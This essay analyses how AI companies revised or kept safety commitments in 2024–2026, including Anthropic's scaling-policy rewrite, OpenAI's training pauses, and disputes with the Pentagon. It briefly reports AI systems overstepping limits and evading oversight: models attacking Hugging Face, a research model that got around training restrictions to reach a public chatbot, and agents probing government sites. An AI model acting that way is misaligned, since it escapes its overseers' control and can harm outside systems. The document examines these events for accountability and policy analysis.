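On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It no longer promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. It divided its safety measures into those it would carry out alone and "industry-wide recommendations" that it would follow only under certain conditions. Protection against theft by foreign governments, for example, became a recommendation.

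Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict future requirements, which it could relax if competitors were careless. It now starts with looser requirements and tightens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change did not weaken the safeguards Anthropic already had in place.

Anthropic made four further revisions by July. Anthropic (2026) still listed the last of these, version 3.4, as current on 2 December.

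| Subject | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if safeguards fell behind, with an exception for careless rivals | Promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its close competitors are all careful | Same promise, but Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
| Future safety work | Safeguards required at each level | Public roadmap of non-binding goals | Unchanged |
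| Reports | Reports on abilities and safeguards (from 2.0) | Assessment of overall risk every three to six months | Anthropic must also disclose that it has removed material |
| Outside review of risk reports | None required | Required if a model is highly capable and the public report omits important information | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers |
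| Staff who see the full report | No equivalent report | All staff with regular clearance | At least 200 employees |

The roadmap contains some goals that outsiders can follow. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. This goal is more informative than a general promise to improve testing, although Anthropic made the comparison with the outsiders itself. Other goals were easier, such as launching some ambitious security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April.

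In its risk reports, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund considered this coverage a real improvement, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. But Anthropic still largely decides what to measure and what to leave out.

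### Who can approve a decision to go ahead

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, decide whether the company has assessed the risks properly and can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The rule is stricter if Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. In that case the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

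This is a sensible safeguard, because a company could use that argument to excuse almost anything. But it depends on someone deciding that the argument has played "a major role", and Anthropic does not say who. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, without its consent.

In an appendix, Anthropic makes three conditional commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead.
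- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will at least match their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when it would be under the most pressure to hurry. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in that situation. Like the conditional pauses in economic theory, the commitments are worth more if companies can check on each other.

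### Anthropic's reasons

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change when it announced version 3.0 was that its danger thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

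Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. It doubted that any company could meet the highest safety requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The new policy gives more weight to competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

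Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral source, but some of what he wrote is unflattering to the company. He said the old policy had produced real safety work. Blocking attempts to get weapons advice from a model required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he thought Anthropic would not have managed it as well without a published requirement.

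Karnofsky thought the higher levels had the opposite effect. Employees understood them to require security against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. Anthropic would face that delay if it admitted that a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a reason to argue that the model had not. This could distort its own assessment of the danger.

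Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would work as a warning. He expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He thought a company would have more credibility in proposing that everyone slow down if it was winning the race.

### The case against the change

Many critics focused more on whether Anthropic had led people to rely on the old promise than on whether the promise was wise. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to break it. The commenter had asked them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities. They replied that this understanding was vague at best, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and outsiders should hold the company to it.

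This is one person's recollection, but it matches what Anthropic told the British government in 2023. Karnofsky replied that he had always presented such policies as a route to regulation and had openly discussed exceptions. He also wished the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. His own record may be consistent, but it doesn't show what other employees told people.

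Another commenter objected to the argument about careless rivals. The commenter argued that a company is cautious because of what it does, so one that moves as fast as a careless company to keep up is no longer cautious. Anthropic could answer that it would still do more safety research and testing than its rivals at the same speed, but it would have to show that the extra work made a difference.

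In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader there asked for evidence that he had called the policy empty beforehand.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report in which the company admitted to high risk would never attract as much attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred that the company be honest about that rather than keep a commitment it would not follow.

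Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He still considers it better to withdraw a commitment openly than to break it silently. If a company withdraws a promise openly, employees, customers and governments can adjust their plans before it acts. But a promise is worth little if the company can withdraw it shortly before it becomes hard to keep.

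### The threshold Anthropic has now reached

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly a major cause. Suppose computing power and efficiency each normally triple every year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so Anthropic would need to see or expect roughly that much in one year.

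In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the relevant section with access to the full report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold by mid-July, although most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned against that view.

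Such a narrow gap supports Anthropic's complaint that the thresholds are ambiguous. Outside review also helped somewhat, since METR said publicly that the published report understated the acceleration. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's November decision was right, because it rested partly on expectations and Anthropic kept some of its forecasts confidential.

When Karnofsky defended the rewrite in February, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. Less than nine months later, Anthropic said it had met the new policy's threshold for accelerated research, which closely resembles one of those old thresholds. The old policy would probably not have forced an immediate pause, because it applied to the abilities of particular models, and Anthropic did not think its newest released model had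 reached the threshold. But the rewrite had removed a very expensive obligation that Anthropic had good reason to expect would soon apply.

The announcement also fits Karnofsky's prediction that a company will be more open about danger when openness does it less harm. In July, Anthropic had narrowed the threshold's definition to exclude steady or slowing progress, yet four months later it declared the threshold met. It now has to do more security research, monitor its own development closely and publish reviewed reports, but it does not have to stop development. Securities law gave it a separate reason to tell investors.

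Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models anyway, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on it to do so.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. It suggested that a typical trigger might be the other project having a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

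OpenAI has never had to break its charter's promise to stop competing with a rival that shares its values and is close to building AGI, because OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions. A company that always considers itself the more responsible developer will never conclude that a rival qualifies. The charter has had no visible effect on how OpenAI competes with Anthropic, although both companies now say that very powerful AI is near.

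In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence within four years, and said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent.

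People could disagree about what the pledge required. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed while the company grew. If its computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would be less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two. OpenAI also did not say how much it would provide in any given year, so it could have planned to provide most of it near the end of the pledge period. Such a plan became hard to believe when OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, although the company said that other research teams would continue the work.

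OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. In the second, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the overall danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

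This was close to the exception Anthropic had written into its own policy six months earlier. Both companies wanted to avoid being the only one to follow strict rules. Such a clause has a weakness: if one company is careless, all the others may relax their rules, even if each would have preferred to stay strict.

OpenAI later deleted the clause without recording the deletion in the framework's list of changes. The deletion made the written policy stricter, so OpenAI had little obvious reason to hide it and may simply have been careless. But a reader who relies on the list would not know that the rule had changed, and OpenAI could remove a safeguard in the same way.

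OpenAI's 2026 rewrite of its safety rules mostly made them more cautious. Axios reported the planned rewrite in August, a few weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It also now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Competition had not eased in the meantime, so companies do not always respond to it by loosening their rules.

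### Google DeepMind, Meta and military use

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether other companies did something similar. Anthropic made almost the same change a year later, which drew far more publicity because Anthropic had more clearly promised to act alone. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for and addressed the possibility of a model resisting being shut down.

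Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which is a smaller change than it sounds. Its original framework, from February 2025, already allowed it to release such a model once safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. But under the old wording, the default was not to release, and someone who wanted to release the model had to justify it. Under the new wording, employees are more likely to begin by asking which safeguards will let them release it.

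The companies have reversed their positions on military use more completely. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it replaced the ban with narrower rules against developing weapons and harming people. It said it wanted clearer principles and mentioned cybersecurity work with the Pentagon's research agency. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

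Unlike the changes to safety frameworks, these reversals directly opened a market. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that would have been very hard to accept under its old rules. Anthropic also sold to the military but kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it lost a Pentagon contract in 2026 because of them.

### Did competition cause the changes?

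Most of these changes came close to some commercial event.

| Change | Date | Stated reason | Commercial event nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lifts its general ban on military use | January 2024 | Clearer principles and room for national security work | Opening of its GPT Store that week |
| OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team | May 2024 | To spread the work across its research teams | Launch of GPT-4o that week |
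| Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance | February 2025 | Competition and geopolitics | Alphabet's annual results that day |
| Anthropic drops its promise to define level 4 tests in advance | March 2025 | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels | Funding round that month |
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals | April 2025 | Others might release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards | $40 billion funding round two weeks earlier |
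| Anthropic removes its promise to pause | February 2026 | One company can't make the industry safe alone | $30 billion funding round twelve days earlier |

A table like this is suggestive but proves very little. Anthropic announced funding rounds in March 2025, September 2025 and February 2026, or about one every six months. At that rate, a policy change on a random date has about a one-in-three chance of falling within a month of a round. If product launches, financial results and government contracts also count, it would be hard to find a date with no event nearby.

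The history of version 3.0 also counts against the idea that a funding round caused the change. Karnofsky wrote that he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before the funding round that preceded its release. The two events could also have the same cause, since a company whose models are improving quickly will attract investors and get closer to its own danger thresholds. Showing that a round caused a change would require evidence such as a request from an investor, a contract term or board minutes.

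None of this rules out a commercial motive. A company that is always raising money is under pressure all year, so a policy change made months from any funding round could be just as commercially motivated.

If companies revised their policies mainly because they had learned more about the risks, they would tighten some rules and loosen others, and most of the changes would be to details. Several revisions fit this pattern well. Anthropic rewrote its definition of biological danger in May 2026 to follow the threat more closely, and OpenAI became stricter after the attack on Hugging Face. But better knowledge of biology or security does not explain why Anthropic removed the promise to pause for every kind of danger at once.

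The thresholds are ambiguous, as the figure of 1.97 shows. This gives a company a reason to redefine them, but not to remove the consequence of crossing them. In 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards without being sure they were necessary, so it could act under uncertainty when the cost was reasonable. The higher levels differed mainly in cost.

Anthropic's complaint about the lack of regulation is closely tied to competition. If a law required every frontier company to pause at the same threshold, a careful company would have much less to lose by pausing. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation than it has. Karnofsky wrote that he had realised some time earlier that strong government action was unlikely, so the lack of regulation explains what the rewrite says better than when it happened.

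Political pressure is the best alternative explanation for the changes in military rules, although it is hard to separate from the wish to sell to the government. It explains version 3.0 less well. On the day Anthropic published it, Amodei was meeting the US defence secretary, who wanted the company to drop its limits on military use. But Anthropic kept those limits, and the Pentagon was not objecting to the pause promise.

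Competition is therefore the best single explanation for the end of the pause promise, and Anthropic itself gives that explanation. But competition could lead a company to drop such a promise either because it fears that less careful developers would take the lead or because it fears losing revenue, and it would give the same explanation in both cases.

The two motives would lead to different behaviour in other situations. A company that was mainly worried about careless rivals would support binding rules even if they reduced its own profits, and would slow down when it had a comfortable lead. Anthropic has promised to slow down in that case, but it also decides whether it has the lead.

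## Pauses, delays and refusals that cost money

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it still slowed down in November. Amodei (2026) announced three measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It had stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which catch dangerous requests, improved. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

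Some news reports confused the first two measures. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay in releasing a model, but the six weeks apply to training. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately, while one that starts training late loses them months later, if at all.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

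Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up nearly half of that lead. But OpenAI, its main rival, had also lost time, pausing some of its training for two weeks in the summer and another eleven days in September. The two companies stopped different kinds of work, so the days can't simply be subtracted, but a company loses less ground from a delay when a competitor has just had one too.

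Anthropic also keeps selling its existing models during the pause, and it can use its chips for other work. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's paragraph about the delay. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving on to later stages of training as usual. Another replied that a sham on this scale would be so egregious that someone inside the company would expose it. Both are guesses, because Anthropic hasn't published the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

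The 42-day delay does little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a median postponement of two to three days, at most 7 percent of the delay. He thought the estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

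This estimate measures only one kind of benefit. Amodei's stated aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Preventing a theft would make the extra six weeks worthwhile even if they did not delay dangerous capabilities.

The 14-day wait could have more effect, despite sounding less impressive, because Anthropic would repeat it with each new frontier model. Amodei also wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how such a wait would affect when superintelligence arrives. It uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not an independent check on Lifland's.

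| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These figures assume that companies keep waiting with each new model while progress speeds up. Anthropic has called its wait an experiment, so it could stop waiting after one model. It also decides which models "advance the frontier". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

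Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At Anthropic's size, that is roughly $100 billion. The announcement may not have caused the rise. Nolan also mentions rumours from the previous weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI, which alone could have excited investors. But if investors do reward caution this generously, a company with no interest in safety would also want to announce a delay.

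Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the first day of trading.

Nolan also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This probably cost more than the late start, because researchers are harder to replace than six weeks of a training schedule. The company can move them back, but some of them would probably tell people outside the company.

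The hold on releases also cost Anthropic sales. Amodei wrote that it had delayed some model launches, but he didn't name the models or say how long they had waited, so outsiders can't estimate the loss. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to wait. If criminals had used a poorly protected model for a serious attack, the company could have faced lawsuits and perhaps another government order to take its models off the market.

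### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped work earlier than Anthropic and had more obvious reasons. Its models attacked Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it determined that a different unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

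According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stressed that its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the attack. But it named the attack and the finding about Astra as the two developments that had made the work more urgent. Without the attack, OpenAI might have paused less or later.

OpenAI wrote that the work had "incurred great cost and delays". Outsiders can check only a small part of this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who estimate that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting lost research time. The continuing cost is larger. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so it would spend about $20 million on monitoring for every $100 million of computing it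 monitors.

The August pause is unusual because OpenAI had promised something like it. Forlini reports that the rule for Critical models in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* committed the company to pausing until it had safeguards. OpenAI paused while the evidence about Astra was still preliminary, though it could have called that evidence inconclusive and carried on. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

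The product delay was short. OpenAI judged that Astra met its conditions for release and had launched it by 11 September, about five weeks after the first warning.

By then OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra was so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Nine days later, OpenAI began its second pause. Training models and running them for customers can require the same chips, so stopping a training run may have helped OpenAI serve its existing paying customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage would have made pausing cheaper.

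OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that the model got around the company's restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision to pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. By OpenAI's dates, however, it had stopped training five days earlier, so it was not reacting to that day's headlines. It announced the pause only several days later, when it most needed to look responsible.

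OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are useful improvements, but almost any company would stop after losing control of its models twice in one summer, because the next escape could damage a customer's systems or lead to a prosecution. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop, which some people had doubted, but they show much less about what it would do without an accident.

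### Delays the government imposed

The US government imposed or requested some of the longest interruptions of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Anthropic's models were off the market for twenty days.

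Anthropic may have lost more immediate revenue in those twenty days than it will lose by training its next model late. But it had no choice, so the loss isn't evidence of its priorities. It is less clear whether OpenAI had a choice. A June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

This makes it harder to call later delays voluntary. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI may have made the decision alone while expecting an order to slow the release if it didn't.

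### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the end of that week to agree. The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. That designation would stop defence contractors from using the company's models in their Pentagon work.

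Amodei refused on 26 February. He argued that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life in ways the law did not yet address. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful orders the military may carry out. Their second point is serious because voters cannot remove a company's chief executive as they can a government.

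The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It accepted all lawful uses and said its contract and technical controls still protected similar limits.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in one case, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation made under the other law while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer harm but gave more weight to the military's control over its suppliers during an armed conflict. These preliminary rulings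 left Anthropic able to work with civilian agencies that spring but shut out of Pentagon contracts.

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic risked. Even if the Pentagon had paid all $200 million in one year, that would have been about 1.4 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the February rate of $14 billion. The designation put much more revenue at risk because other customers might leave. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

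Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Its Claude app reached the top of Apple's US chart for free apps that weekend, and employees of rival companies publicly supported its position. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter exceeded what its February rate implied for a whole year. Most of this growth probably had nothing to do with the refusal, since businesses were buying Claude mainly to write software, but it suggests that customers didn't leave on the scale Rao had feared.

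When Amodei refused, though, he knew about the threat and couldn't have known that sales would hold up. A decision should be judged by the loss the company expected at the time. This is also one of the few cases in which a rival faced a similar choice within days and decided differently, although that rival, OpenAI, would dispute that it gave up the limits Amodei refused to drop.

Anthropic's refusal is narrower evidence than it may seem. It covered two uses of models that the company had already built, and Anthropic went on building more powerful ones. A company could refuse to support mass surveillance and still race to build superintelligence.

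### Agreeing to slow down together

Amodei first called for slower development on 12 September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that industry and democratic governments manage the pace together, and that the United States try to coordinate with China. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did. By the end of November it had brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so outsiders can already see that it kept at least part of this promise.

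According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. None of the three agreed to stop alone. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found governments more divided. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the companies, combined with government measures that change their incentives. Employees have made a similar point in *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories and describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down unilaterally.

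In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period, and would let the government block training or release. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. They would also rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on officials to judge whether each model is safe.

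On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A subscriber could argue that such an agreement leaves customers paying the same price for a product that improves more slowly.

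Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down by itself, and several may do so at the same time, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour does not support a claim without facts that suggest an agreement. The subscribers therefore need more than evidence that several chief executives liked the same essay. If the subscribers won, the companies would owe them three times their losses.

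Good intentions give the companies limited protection under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A court might treat a shared testing standard more leniently than a shared promise to train fewer models, because the standard doesn't directly limit what companies produce.

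Antitrust law is particularly awkward for conditional promises. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive explained on a call with analysts the terms on which it would end a price war with its rival. The regulator treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival hadn't accepted. The most useful kind of promise for safety is one in which an AI company says exactly when it would pause and how its rivals could prove that they had paused too, but the company's lawyers might prefer something vaguer.

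Companies take less legal risk by asking for a law together than by agreeing among themselves to pause, since courts protect joint lobbying and a company that obeys an order to pause isn't colluding. This may be one reason they address so many of their statements to governments. Because requesting legislation is the legally safest thing a company can say about slowing down, it is weak evidence that the company is willing to do so.

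Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. He was right about most of what a company can do for safety, including everything in OpenAI's two pauses. But Amodei's concern applies to a joint slowdown, because companies would need to tell each other about their training plans, which competitors normally shouldn't share. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help less than a waiver because it doesn't stop customers from suing.

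### Would a less careful company have done the same?

All of these acts have other possible explanations besides concern for safety.

| Act | Who decided | Promised beforehand? | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Anthropic, under threat | Yes, in its terms of use | Keeping staff, reputation |
| Anthropic holds back new models | Anthropic | No | Avoiding lawsuits or a government order |
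| Anthropic moves staff to safety work | Anthropic | No | Protecting its models from theft |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Anthropic | No | Normal gap between training runs, security |
| OpenAI pauses in August | OpenAI | Yes, at the Critical threshold | Repairing security after an attack |
| OpenAI pauses in September | OpenAI | No specific promise | The same, and perhaps a shortage of chips |
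| Anthropic withdraws two models in June | US government | No | A legal order |

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest costly signal. A company that cared only about sales could have accepted the terms, kept the contract and avoided a threat to billions of dollars in revenue. Such a company might still have refused for fear of losing staff, but then its employees' values would have been influencing its decisions, which still matters for predicting what it will do next.

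Moving more than 100 people away from building models is the next most convincing act, and it bears more directly on catastrophic risk. The hold on releases might be just as convincing if Anthropic published the dates. OpenAI's August pause is weak evidence about its values, but it is good evidence that its framework had some effect when a model came close to the threshold. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's view that pausing hurt it competitively. It probably did, but continuing with broken security could have hurt it more.

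The pretraining delay is the hardest to judge. Model weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so even a purely commercial company would want to protect them before training a better model. The embedded evaluators could help by reporting what the chips were used for during the six weeks and what standard the new run had to meet. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. If it does wait longer while OpenAI is training at full speed again, the delay will be much harder to dismiss as a convenient gap in the schedule.

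## What employees, former employees and court records show

One argument for believing in Anthropic's training delay is that an employee would probably expose a fake one. This assumes that employees know the real schedule and can risk talking about it. They usually know more than outsiders, who can see that a company closed a team or held back a model but have to guess why. Employees hear the reasons, see which teams get chips, and remember what managers promised them when they joined.

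### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

A few days after resigning from OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, Jan Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He wanted much more effort to go into security, monitoring and preparing for more powerful models, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Leike's "shiny products" remark with later resignations.

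Leike was in a good position to judge, because he knew what his team had asked for and what it had received. He joined Anthropic later that month, which gave him an interest in making OpenAI look careless. But by then Altman had already conceded that part of the criticism was right.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team that April, told Fortune in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the company remained. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. The count depends on who Kokotajlo considered a safety researcher, but ordinary turnover would not usually remove nearly half of a group in a few months.

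OpenAI's exit agreements had made it hard for former employees to speak. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or disclose the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, refused and expected to lose about $1.7 million, which he put at roughly 85 percent of his family's wealth.

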